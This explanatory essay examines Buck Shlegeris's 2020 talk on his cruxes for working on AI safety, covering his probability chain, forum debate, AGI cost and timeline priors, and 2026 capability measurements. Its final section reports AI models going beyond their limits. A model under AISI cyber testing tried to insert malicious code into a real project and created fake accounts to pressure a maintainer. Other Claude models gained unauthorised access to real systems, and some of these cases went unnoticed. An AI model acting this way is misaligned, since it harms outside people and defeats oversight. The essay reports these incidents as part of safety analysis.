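# Buck Shlegeris's "My personal cruxes for working on AI safety"

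## What did Shlegeris argue, and what does his 14 per cent mean?

Buck Shlegeris gave the talk *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* to the Stanford Effective Altruism club on 19 January 2020 and posted an edited transcript on the EA Forum, an online discussion site for effective altruists, on 13 February. He was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on keeping very capable AI systems from doing serious harm. According to his website, he later became chief technology officer of Redwood Research. In the talk, he named five beliefs that led him to work on AI safety, gave each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 14%. The post won an EA Forum Prize for February 2020.

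Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how their money and working time can do the most good. Someone choosing a career on this basis has to compare problems, and even a grave problem may be the wrong one for them to work on. adamShimi, a commenter on the post, observed that Shlegeris was looking for "priority arguments", reasons to think AI safety was the best use of his time, rather than reasons for anybody at all to do such research. adamShimi added that pure mathematics is never the priority either, yet the world would be worse off without mathematicians. Shlegeris agreed that the talk assumed the aim was to find the best use of one's time, though he was unsure how much pure mathematics has contributed to technology.

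A crux, as Shlegeris used the term, is a belief you couldn't drop without changing your decision. For example, he told the audience that he would give AI safety a lower priority if he expected whole-brain emulation (scanning a human brain and running it on a computer) to arrive before advanced AI. His belief about which comes first is therefore a crux for him. Many true and interesting claims about AI are not cruxes for him, because his plans would stay the same if they turned out to be false.

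### An argument with its gaps marked

Shlegeris said at the outset that he would present the argument that persuaded him, rather than try to build one that should persuade everyone. He first came across the case for AI safety online, at about fifteen. The case was that powerful AI would make the world very different, that nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue what its developers or users intend), and that almost any goal it might have would lead it to kill everyone. The conclusion was that some people should study the problem.

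He still thought this suggestive, but he called it a heuristic argument, too loose to use the way an engineer would and unclear about where its holes are. One hole is timing. If AI were 500 years away and whole-brain emulation or nanotechnology were 20 years away, nobody should be working on AI safety now, even though every sentence of the teenage version could still be true.

His remedy was to write an end-to-end story that lists every step needed for the work to do good, with a question mark beside any step he could not defend. If the only support for a step is that other effective altruists seem clever and appear to believe it, he would write that down too. Readers can then see which steps he takes on trust.

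He also described two ways of listening to someone like him. One is to learn to predict what the speaker would say, as he did with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose opinions he valued even when he did not know the reasons behind them. The other, which he recommended at least some of the time, is to treat the talk as "scrap parts", judging each argument separately and keeping only the convincing ones. This suits his case, since a listener who rejects one of his estimates can substitute another and recompute the result.

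Shlegeris edited the transcript with Linchuan Zhang and Rob Bensinger, partly for clarity and partly, he wrote, to "have me say smarter things than I actually said". He warned that his views had shifted over the previous year and that in another year he would probably think many of his remarks were dumb.

### The five cruxes and their product

In the talk, Shlegeris used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a machine that can do all the kinds of intellectual work that humans do. He called an event a "big deal" if it would be so disruptive that there is no point in making concrete plans for after it. He compared this to an alien invasion due in a year, which would make almost any five-year plan useless.

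| | Belief | Estimate, given the beliefs above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AGI would be a big deal if it appeared in a world like the present one | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | AGI is plausibly less than 50 years away, and is the next big deal | 60% | 57% |
| 3 | People can do good by thinking ahead about AGI | 70% | 39.9% |
| 4 | Developers would use good alignment solutions | 70% | 27.9% |
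| 5 | Shlegeris's own research is the right kind | 50% | 14.0% |

Each estimate is conditional, meaning that it assumes the earlier beliefs are true. Shlegeris said he gets confused about this every time he does the exercise. The estimates must be conditional because the probability that A and B are both true equals the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. The same rule extends to any number of steps, and here it gives 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.13965, or 13.97%.

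The 95% in the table is the highest probability Shlegeris allows himself, because he once made an error with a very confident number. The 60% covers both a date and an order of events, so the claim would be false if AI progressed too slowly or if a catastrophic pandemic came first. He gave the last figure as "Maybe 50%?" and could say little to support it because MIRI kept its research private by default.

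The 70% for thinking ahead is the strangest of these figures. Shlegeris said he had in mind something more like a discount on the value of early work, and that a probability was not really the natural measure here. An expected value calculation can include both discounts and probabilities, but if one of the factors is a discount, the product is not strictly a probability.

Modest changes to the inputs change the result a lot. If the 95% stays fixed, raising each of the other four estimates by ten percentage points increases the product to about 26%, and lowering each by ten points reduces it to about 7%. This range is wide for errors of that size, because errors in different directions would partly cancel. But ten points is a small error for numbers that Shlegeris gave aloud at the end of a long talk, one of them with a question mark. His reasoning does not depend on whether the answer is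 12% or 17%.

### "14% chance of what?"

The 14 per cent is not a forecast of disaster, and it can rise even as the danger from AI falls. If AI developers turn out to be conscientious and willing to adopt any decent safety method, the estimate for the fourth belief goes up, which raises the overall figure.

Within a day of the post, commenters were disputing what the 14% measures. G Gordon Worley III wrote that he was surprised it was so high. He would put the chance that any particular person's AI safety work produces a positive outcome below 1%. He still thought the work worth doing, because the payoff is so large that even a small chance of it outweighs the alternatives. Another commenter, reallyeli, shared his intuition and asked, "14% chance of what?"

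RomeoStevens answered that the figure is the chance that all the propositions are true in the way that favours AI work over other work. reallyeli still wanted to know how somebody looking back from the future would tell whether the choice had been right. One test is whether the person's work directly saved the world. Another is whether the person, knowing how things turned out, would make the same choice again. These tests could give very different percentages. RomeoStevens replied that judging a decision in hindsight is a different question with different cruxes. They did not settle whether they disagreed, and Shlegeris did not join the exchange.

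RomeoStevens's reading fits the talk best and removes most of the conflict with Worley. Even if all five beliefs are true, Shlegeris's research could make no difference, because other people would have found the same results or because the decisive problem lay elsewhere. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that his work would be decisive in 5% of the worlds where the five beliefs hold. Then the chance that his work is decisive is 14% × 5%, or 0.7%, which is within Worley's bound.

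On this reading, Shlegeris's own numbers imply an 86% chance that at least one of the five beliefs is false, yet he went to work on AI safety. That is consistent if a crux only has to be likely enough to justify the work, even if that is less than 50%. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, made the same point about timelines in the discussion. He said timelines alone would change his mind about the second crux only if someone persuaded him that the chance of transformative AI within 50 years was below about 10%.

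During questions, a student asked whether MIRI chose its projects using this kind of reasoning, and Shlegeris said no. He uses it when he asks himself whether he should have a different job, such as building up the effective altruism movement by giving talks to students. He mostly deferred to Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, on which technical projects to choose.

The 14% alone isn't enough to judge whether Shlegeris chose well between jobs. He gave no matching estimate for movement-building, and he didn't estimate how much good would follow if all five beliefs held. He also gave no separate estimates of two quantities that effective altruists would normally expect: how likely disaster is if nobody does safety research in advance, and how neglected the field is. When someone asked how probable an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential) must be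 to deserve attention over the others, he promised to come back to the question. He later ranked some rival risks but never named a threshold. In a note added after the talk, he wrote that the 14% was somewhat lower than his actual enthusiasm for the work.

### Other routes to the same end

Some of that gap may come from what he left out of the chain. Shah's main comment on the post was that his own reasons for doing safety research look quite different. Shlegeris's story runs through a single channel, in which researchers solve the technical problem and developers then apply the solution. Shah listed three more:

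- Field building. Research done now trains people who will be able to analyse the problem later, when there is better evidence about what powerful AI systems look like.
- Credibility. Developers have to listen to safety researchers before any solution can help, and a record of good work gives them a reason to.
- Strategy. Research can show which systems are risky and which are fine. Since nobody wants an unsafe system, that knowledge alone makes people less likely to build one.

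For this reason, Shah said, cruxes 3 to 5 were not cruxes for him. Even if he learned that present-day research would never yield a usable alignment method, he could carry on, because students would still be learning how to do research. He kept cruxes 1 and 2, because none of his routes to impact would achieve much if AGI is unimportant or very far off.

Shlegeris replied the same day that he also considered these routes plausible and important, and that researchers should think about which one they are aiming for. In the talk, he had mentioned field building among the reasons for starting early that he called "lame". In another reply he said that many safety researchers see building a strong research community as their main path to impact, and so tend to do different research from his.

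Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that one particular route works. When there are several routes, the chance that at least one works is higher, unless the others succeed only where the first does. The first two cruxes, at 57% together, can be treated as common to all routes. The last three together give 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.50, or 24.5%, for the direct technical route. If a second, independent route had a 20% chance of working, both would fail with probability 0.755 × 0.80 = 0.604, so at least one would work with probability 0.396. Multiplying that by 57% gives about 23% instead of 14%. The 20% is made up, and the routes are surely not independent in practice, since a field that produces no useful results will probably find it harder to win credibility. But even if every number in the table is right, 14% is too low as an estimate of the chance that safety work of any kind would succeed.

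### The multiple-stage objection

The best-known chain of this sort in the AI safety literature came a year later. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the danger itself. His premises concern what happens by 2070:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand power (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
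- Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
- Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
- This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
- That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, so his estimate is at least as sensitive to its premises as Shlegeris's.

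The two calculations answer different questions. Shlegeris is concerned entirely with which interventions could lower the risk and how they compare with work on other problems, questions that Carlsmith explicitly sets aside. But Shlegeris's calculation has no steps corresponding to Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises, where most of the doubt about catastrophe lies.

Both are open to an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI. Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for splitting an event into stages, assigning each a probability and multiplying these to get a small number. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each and arrived at about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's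 method implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

Yudkowsky identified three errors behind such results. People fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the early stages had gone well, so they don't properly condition their later estimates on that success. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. They also prefer moderate numbers, so anyone can push a probability towards zero by adding stages.

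Soares made the last complaint precise in his *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. For six steps that is about 1.5%. Using a three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument, Soares put the chance of catastrophe at 77%, and he suspected that even this was too low. Carlsmith replied that some claims really are conjunctive, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Multiplying is right in such cases, and the skill is in dividing an argument where it naturally divides.

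The method has other defenders. Jeff Kaufman had used a long chain of probabilities to estimate how likely cryonics, the freezing of people for later revival, was to work, and Yudkowsky had cited it as an egregious case. Kaufman responded to the criticism in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). In a reply beneath Yudkowsky's text, he said that his estimates had been conditional all along and asked for more examples of how the technique performs before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter there relayed a report from a participant in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, that the top forecasters used the technique all the time.

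Five steps at even odds would give about 3%, but Shlegeris's steps average roughly 67%, so his total is well above that. His refusal to go beyond 95% is the sort of caution Yudkowsky warns about, but it barely affects the result, since using 100% instead would raise the product only to 14.7%. It matters more whether he estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. If people can make progress on alignment years in advance, that is some evidence for the kind of early theoretical work MIRI was doing, so the estimate for his own research should rise once the third crux is granted. Raising it from 50% to 70% would bring the total to just under 20%. He said he was conditioning on the earlier steps, but nobody can check whether he adjusted his estimates enough.

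The steps look like Carlsmith's genuine conjunctions, because prevention requires both an alignment method and a developer willing to use it. Yudkowsky's point about neglected alternatives, which Shah had in effect already made, is more damaging. But correcting for it can inflate the estimate, as the title of an EA Forum post, *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, indicates. Five routes with a 20% chance each, if treated as independent, give a 67% chance that at least one succeeds, and someone who wants a higher number can keep adding routes.

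## Why did he expect AGI to matter and to come within 50 years?

AI safety research isn't worth much if AGI would change little or won't come for a century. Shlegeris thought it almost obvious that AGI would matter, because humans have arranged the world to suit themselves, and a machine with comparable intelligence might arrange it differently, for better or worse. He limited this claim to a world like the present one, since AGI would matter less in a world that already had whole-brain emulations. An audience member suggested that AGI also wouldn't matter if it refused to cooperate with anyone and had no interest in doing harm. Shlegeris agreed, but thought such an AGI unlikely.

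### The price of an hour's work

His own main objection was that he hadn't mentioned cost. He told the audience that what matters is the price of running the machine long enough to do an hour of human intellectual work. He started with someone who makes a billion dollars in a year of 2,000 working hours, which is $500,000 an hour. An AGI with average human intelligence would change very little at that price, since nobody pays an average person anything close to it. At $100 an hour, roughly the cost of a well-trained knowledge worker in a rich country, he thought life would get "pretty interesting". He called $10 an hour "really, really wild" and $1 "just absurd".

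He had one rough estimate of where AGI might fall on this scale. Renting enough Amazon servers to match the computation in a human brain would cost about $6 an hour, according to people he trusted, though he knew of no public citation for the figure. They reasoned that the brain's components are too noisy for it to rely on more than about three decimal places in how hard a synapse fires, which limits how much useful computing it can do. Shlegeris called the result an uncertain median guess and expected a real brain emulation to cost more. But if it is even roughly right, AGI doesn't exist yet because people don't know how to build it, not because the hardware is too expensive.

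He also suggested imagining that AGI costs $10,000 an hour in its first year and that the price halves every 18 months, roughly as the price of a transistor has. The price would reach $100 after about 10 years (6.6 halvings), $10 after about 15 and $1 after about 20. Shlegeris guessed that the real fall would be faster, perhaps tenfold a year for a couple of years. He also expected the first AGI to make little profit, because if something is worth a million dollars and its price is falling steadily, people will probably first buy it when it costs about a million dollars. He expected the upheaval to come in the years after that.

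He thought training, the one-off process of producing a model, would probably cost far more than running it. An AGI that cost $500,000 an hour to run would probably have cost so much to train that the project would have failed at that stage. So anyone who can afford to train an AGI can probably afford to run it. He would have been very surprised if people trained one and never got the running cost below $1 million an hour, because evolution would then have produced a vastly cheaper way of thinking than engineers ever could.

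Neel Nanda, a commenter on *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, pointed out that the argument about price doesn't fit well with the rest of the talk. Cheap AGI would upset everyone's plans because of its economic effects, but the research Shlegeris was defending is about the first AGI, when the price is likely to be highest. Nanda's best guess was that the first crux is a reason to prioritize AGI over other causes and has no bearing on how severe the threat is. That is mostly right, but Shlegeris did connect price to the threat at one point, when he said that if a machine costs enough to run, nobody can run it for long enough for anything bad to happen.

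AI prices can now be compared with his scale, although companies charge by the token (a word or a piece of one) and not by the hour. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. Ten dollars split evenly between the two buys 625,000 tokens of input and 125,000 of output, and the output alone is about as long as a book. If the model needs no more than that to do an hour of someone's work, it is in the range that Shlegeris called really wild. If it needs ten times as much, the hour's work costs $100. An AI agent, meaning a model that works through a task by itself, may reread the same files many times, which can use up the input tokens quickly.

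Cost still matters to buyers. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. They built their benchmark around fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, where they expect the strongest models to matter most. This fits Shlegeris's point about profit, since the first buyers should be those who value an hour of thinking most. But all these prices are for work that current models can do, and AGI as he defines it must also do the work they can't.

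### What might come first

The second crux fails if something else overturns everybody's plans before AGI does, and people should then probably work on that instead. Shlegeris collected candidates from the audience and ranked them by how likely they were to make the crux false:

1. Biosecurity risks, such as an engineered pandemic.
2. Stable dystopias, nuclear or major-power war, and whole-brain emulation, which he ranked together.
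3. Climate change.
4. Supervolcanoes and asteroids.

Natural disasters came last because the Earth's history contains very few that would kill everyone if they happened today. That record doesn't apply to climate change, which humans cause, but Shlegeris's impression was that experts thought it quite unlikely to do enough damage to count as a global catastrophe. He also considered a stable dystopia, meaning something like an empire with immortal rulers, perfect surveillance and reliable lie detection. He knew of no technical reason why this couldn't exist, and thought it might be a lot easier to build than AGI. Whole-brain emulation seemed further off because nobody can scan a brain in enough detail. One scheme he mentioned, putting a tiny radio transmitter on every neuron, would set the brain on fire. He also considered widespread genetic engineering of humans a big deal, but said he didn't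 know how it compared with AI and didn't want to talk about it then.

He put AGI ahead of all of these mainly because so many people were trying to build it. Many people have jobs making powerful machine learning systems, while very few clever people devote their lives to finding ways to kill everyone with synthetic biology. He could fairly easily imagine a world in which no brilliant person ever tried to end humanity, but he found it hard to imagine one in which nobody tried to build very capable AI.

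This argument applies better to terrorism than to biological risk in general. A laboratory accident or a state weapons programme could start a catastrophic pandemic without anyone wanting to kill everyone. Comparing the number of people trying is also not enough, because engineering a pandemic may take far fewer attempts than building AGI. Covid-19 was already spreading in China on the day of the talk. It killed millions of people, far fewer than the billion deaths Shlegeris used as a rough benchmark for events of this kind.

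adamShimi questioned whether an earlier big deal would make safety work pointless at all. In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson starts from a world with whole-brain emulations and uses existing science to work out what it would be like. If that can be done, then plans can reach past a big deal, with more uncertainty. On this view an earlier rival reduces the value of AI safety work without wiping it out, and the order of events matters less than Shlegeris assumed.

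He set the limit at 50 years because most of the ways he thought his work might make a difference looked very unlikely to succeed if AGI was further away than that. He said it is especially hard to do research now that improves a single event 50 years later. If he learned that AGI could not arrive within 50 years, he would rethink his life plans, even if he expected nothing else dramatic to happen in the next century. A commenter, Khorton, wrote that she had perhaps never seen anyone admit this before.

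### Drawing balls from an urn

To estimate when AGI would arrive, Shlegeris started with Laplace's law of succession. He treated each year in which people try to build an AGI as a draw from an urn, where a white ball means they succeed and a black ball means they don't. The proportion of white balls, *p*, is unknown, so the rule starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each black ball is evidence against high values of *p*. The first rules out *p* = 1, but no number of them counts against *p* = 0. After *n* black balls, the chance that the next ball is white is 1/(*n* + 2).

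Shlegeris counted from about 1960, so he had 60 failures and a 1 in 62 chance of AGI in the following year. To get the chance over 50 years, first work out the chance that every one of those years fails. The chance of failure is 61/62 in the first year, 62/63 in the second (given that the first failed), and so on:

61/62 × 62/63 × … × 110/111 = 61/111

Nearly all the terms cancel, so the chance of at least one success is 50/111, or 45%, which Shlegeris gave as "around 40%". The chance reaches 50% after 61 years. He noted that, under this rule, you should always expect to wait about as long as you have already waited.

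A student objected that the step of one year was arbitrary and that God might as well draw a ball every second. Shlegeris answered that shorter steps make each draw less likely to succeed but allow more draws. The arithmetic supports him, since with monthly steps there have been 720 failures and 600 draws remain, which gives a chance of 600/1,321, or 45.4%. However short the steps are, the chance stays below 50/110, or 45.5%.

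Changing what counts as a draw matters much more than changing its length. If God draws once for every year of work by one researcher, the chance of AGI reaches 50% when the total amount of research doubles. In a field that grows by 10% a year, that takes about seven years. Shlegeris said this version gave a 50% chance in ten years "or something insane like that, maybe less".

In the version of the argument he found most convincing, AGI might need machine learning about as good as that of 2020, plus many clever people who decided at 18 to go into the field and later try to build it. He guessed that ten times as many people were making that decision as a decade earlier. If each of them is a draw from the urn, the draws are coming much faster than they used to. These considerations left him about 70% confident at the time that AGI would come within 50 years.

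He gives the whole crux 60%. Combined with that 70%, this implies about an 86% chance that AGI, if it arrives within 50 years, beats everything else on his list. The remaining 14% covers engineered pandemics, dystopia, war and all the other items together.

### A prior that gives the answer away

The problem with the urn model is its uniform prior, which has an average of one half and so implies that the people who began AI research had a 50% chance of finishing within a year. A commenter called omernev made this objection three days after the post appeared. omernev wrote that the question is whether the chance of AGI in 50 years is substantial or negligible, and that whether it is 20% or 40% makes little difference to the decision. Starting at 50% a year builds in the answer "substantial", and 60 observations are too few to change it.

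During the talk, an audience member had asked what stops the same argument from applying to anything else. Shlegeris used the example of summoning a demon, and said the chance is small because people had been trying for about 5,000 years. omernev responded by inventing a new demon that nobody had tried to summon before this year. After one failure, the rule gives this demon a 1 in 3 chance of appearing next year and a 96% chance within 50 years, far higher than for the old demons.

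Shlegeris defended the rule as a limit on how foolish a forecaster can be. His example was someone who gives a 50% chance of nuclear war with China within three years. He said nuclear weapons had existed for 80 years, and after that long without such a war the rule gives a chance of 3/84, or under 4%. He also used the rule to explain why he worried less about nuclear war than about AGI, but it doesn't justify that ranking. Over 50 years it gives nuclear war a chance of 50/131, or 38%, not far below its 45% for AGI. Even over 25 years it gives 24%, well above the 14% that his estimates leave for all of AGI's rivals together. His ranking has to rest instead on the number of people working towards each outcome. Linchuan Zhang raised a further difficulty in a note to the transcript, which is that people can only look back on histories that somebody survived.

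Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, keeps the urn model but replaces its starting point. He notes that Laplace's rule would have implied a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years of research. That figure is also very sensitive to the length of a step, changing to 83% with two-year steps and 99% with monthly ones. After sixty years of failures, this problem is harder to see, but the optimistic starting point that causes it still affects the estimate.

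In Davidson's version, you choose a chance of success for the first year, 1/*N*. With the simplest setting for how fast beliefs respond to failure, the chance for the next year after *n* years of failure is 1/(*N* + *n*). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson prefers a first-year chance of 1/300, within a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. One of his reasons is the record of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. His 11 examples have a median time to completion of 75 years. He describes all his arguments for the range as fairly weak.

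Applied to Shlegeris's 60 failures, these starting points give very different forecasts:

| Chance in the first year | Chance next year, after 60 failures | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/62 | 45% |
| 1/100 | 1/160 | 24% |
| 1/300 | 1/360 | 12% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,060 | 4.5% |

If the yearly chance starts at 1/300, the chance of AGI within 50 years is 50/409. Past failures matter much less here, since they only lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/360. Nearly all of the pessimism comes from the initial assumption that projects like this take a long time.

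Davidson also tested the idea behind Shlegeris's second urn. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 is 4% when each calendar year counts as a trial. It rises to 8% when he counts growth in total researcher-years, and to 15% when he counts growth in computing power. Accounting for the field's rapid growth therefore makes AGI by 2036 two to four times as likely, but from a low starting figure. Even odds within ten years came mostly from the uniform prior. His overall estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives about 11% by 2050.

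Khorton asked Shlegeris what probability would persuade him that AI safety needed no more recruits, and he gave no number. Shah gave the only threshold in the discussion, about 10%, in a reply on 26 February 2020 to Matthew Barnett, who doubted the second crux. Barnett accepted the point and added that even at 2% he would want perhaps 20 or 30 people working on the problem.

The repaired urn gives 12%, just above Shah's threshold, and a first-year chance below about 1 in 390 would put the result under it. So in 2020, the record of AI research alone could not settle the second crux either way. Shlegeris's 70% depended on his belief that machine learning had reached about the level that AGI needs.

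### What has happened since

The urn model doesn't factor in how close researchers have come to AGI. Six more years without AGI lower Davidson's central estimate of the yearly chance of AGI from 1/360 to 1/366, whatever researchers achieved in those years. Davidson lists this among the weaknesses of his method, and by 2026 it matters more than anything in the table.

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that the model completes half of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025. The tasks are mostly software and have checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the longest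 horizon would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in a little under two years.

Outsiders have tested how reliable these numbers are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal distances on METR's chart therefore don't represent equal increases in difficulty, which is a reason for caution about the two-year extrapolation.

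Even forecasters who know the measure well have been surprised by the speed. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. METR's November estimate of 27 hours looks close to her forecast, but it comes from a newer and harder set of tasks.

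The larger doubt is whether success on checkable tasks carries over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with internal figures on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR found a similar weakness when it added tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

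Epoch AI, a research group, tested AI models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models scored 65% on average against the standard the group expects of its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but none of the six models tested fully met the standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

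These weaknesses may not last long, because AI now speeds up the research that improves it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributes most of the speedup to help from AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

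Whether AGI has nearly arrived depends partly on how to classify AI with uneven abilities, an issue Denise Melchin raised in a 2020 comment on Shlegeris's post. If AI became much better than humans at half of all tasks and stayed bad at the rest, she wrote, it would apparently not be AGI by his definition, but it might change the world just as much. Models in 2026 are somewhat uneven in this way. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asks whether AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, and answers "almost". Shlegeris's definition is stricter because it covers all the kinds of intellectual work that humans do, and the models do not yet meet it.

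His 50 years run until 2070. By Shah's standard, someone rejecting the second crux on timing alone would now need to be more than 90% confident that AI will not transform the world in the next 43 years. Neither Naam's figures nor Epoch AI's results support anything close to that confidence. They help estimate whether the transformation will take a few years or a few decades, and either would fall within Shlegeris's limit.

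## Can safety research done years in advance help?

Even if AGI arrives within 50 years, people who want it to go well might do better to wait. Shlegeris's third crux is that researchers can already answer technical questions in a way that will make AI go better. In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, he called this claim "kind of sketchy" and thought people didn't challenge it enough. He himself raised the objections that serious problems tend to solve themselves and that thinking ahead is hard.

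### Nobody forgets the food

Shlegeris imagined someone warning that most designs for a spaceship to Mars carry too little food for the three-month journey, so the crew would starve. He thought it would be stupid to work on this, because the people boarding don't want to starve and will pack enough. His other example was a car with a gun in the steering wheel that shoots the driver in the face, which could kill billions of people if everyone bought one, but nobody would. He considered this a really good default argument against working on such problems, and said that anyone who thinks AI safety is important has to explain why AI is different.

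adamShimi replied that these two problems have three convenient features. People have personal and economic reasons to fix them, anyone who meets them can see them, and there is still time to fix them at that point. He doubted that AGI has all three. Shlegeris gave a mixed answer on each:

- Hardly anyone wants to kill everyone, and an AI system that isn't aligned with its users is much less useful to them. But developers may have strong incentives to be reckless and deploy quickly.
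- Alignment problems may be fairly obvious if AI improves gradually, because weaker systems will do damage that falls short of catastrophe. This depends on how fast AI progresses.
- If weaker systems misbehave first, people can still put more effort into aligning the stronger ones that follow, and hopefully won't lose much of the value of the future.

The second and third answers depend on weaker systems failing visibly before stronger ones exist, and on somebody responding by fixing the cause. Shlegeris soon argued that people might not fix the cause.

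### How likely is disaster by default?

In April 2020, a podcast host asked Shlegeris and Shah how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe. Shah said 5% and Shlegeris said 50%.

Shah had partly based his answer on an interview he gave in August 2019. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he guessed that there was roughly a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction "by adversarially optimizing against humans", assuming no further help from longtermists, people who give great weight to the long-run future. The estimate covers only cases where an AI system pursues a goal that conflicts with what humans want, not other ways AI could go badly wrong. In a comment on a summary posted by Bergal, one of the interviewers, Shah wrote that on another day he might have said 80% or 95%.

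He was optimistic mainly because he expected AI to develop gradually, which would let researchers correct mistakes as they went. He expected them to deal with the cause of a failure instead of patching it and redeploying the system. He cited the large amount of research on fairness that began after someone noticed AI systems weren't particularly fair. He also thought more powerful systems would be easier to understand, because they would use concepts that humans use.

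Shah put the risk at 10% if longtermists did nothing more and at 5% with their help, which suggests he thought their safety work would roughly halve it. The comparison is loose because the 5% was for existential risk in general. Still, someone who expects things to go well by default can have a strong reason to do safety research.

Shlegeris gave researchers a 30% chance of finding, in time, alignment methods that cost very little extra to use. If things always go well when such methods exist, his 50% overall chance of disaster implies a chance of about 71% when they don't. Shah thought 30% was a bit high. He was more hopeful overall partly because he saw perhaps a 30% chance that the first thing developers try will work, whereas Shlegeris was almost sure there would be a problem to solve. Shlegeris thought they disagreed mainly about how well people would coordinate and how strong the incentives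 for alignment would be.

Shlegeris argued that companies often tolerate small misalignments for years. He gives nearly every Uber driver five stars, including those he finds less pleasant, and Uber doesn't try very hard to get more informative ratings. He expected the same of AI advice services. A city government buying planning advice may not be able to tell good advice from advice that merely sounds good, so it won't pay more for the better-aligned product. Shah replied that investment in alignment would grow as AI took on more important work, and that embarrassing failures would speed this up. His hypothetical example was an AI cashier that gives away meals to earn bigger tips.

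They also disagreed about how much researchers can learn from such failures. Shah thought it was really difficult to solve problems in advance and valued the chance to test methods on actual systems. Shlegeris answered that some safety problems occur in an AI as capable as a human but not in one about as capable as a dog, so researchers may be unable to test the most important parts of their methods.

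### Early failures in 2026

Researchers now have real failures to study. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. AISI (2026) reported that the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model was asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and it went outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and it was running without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. These results don't show how often it would behave this way in ordinary use.

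The incident fits Shah's prediction that AI would fail in minor ways first. It fits adamShimi's second condition less well, because people can easily miss a failure of this kind. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team found this one after noticing unusual data transfers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the set that contained this incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

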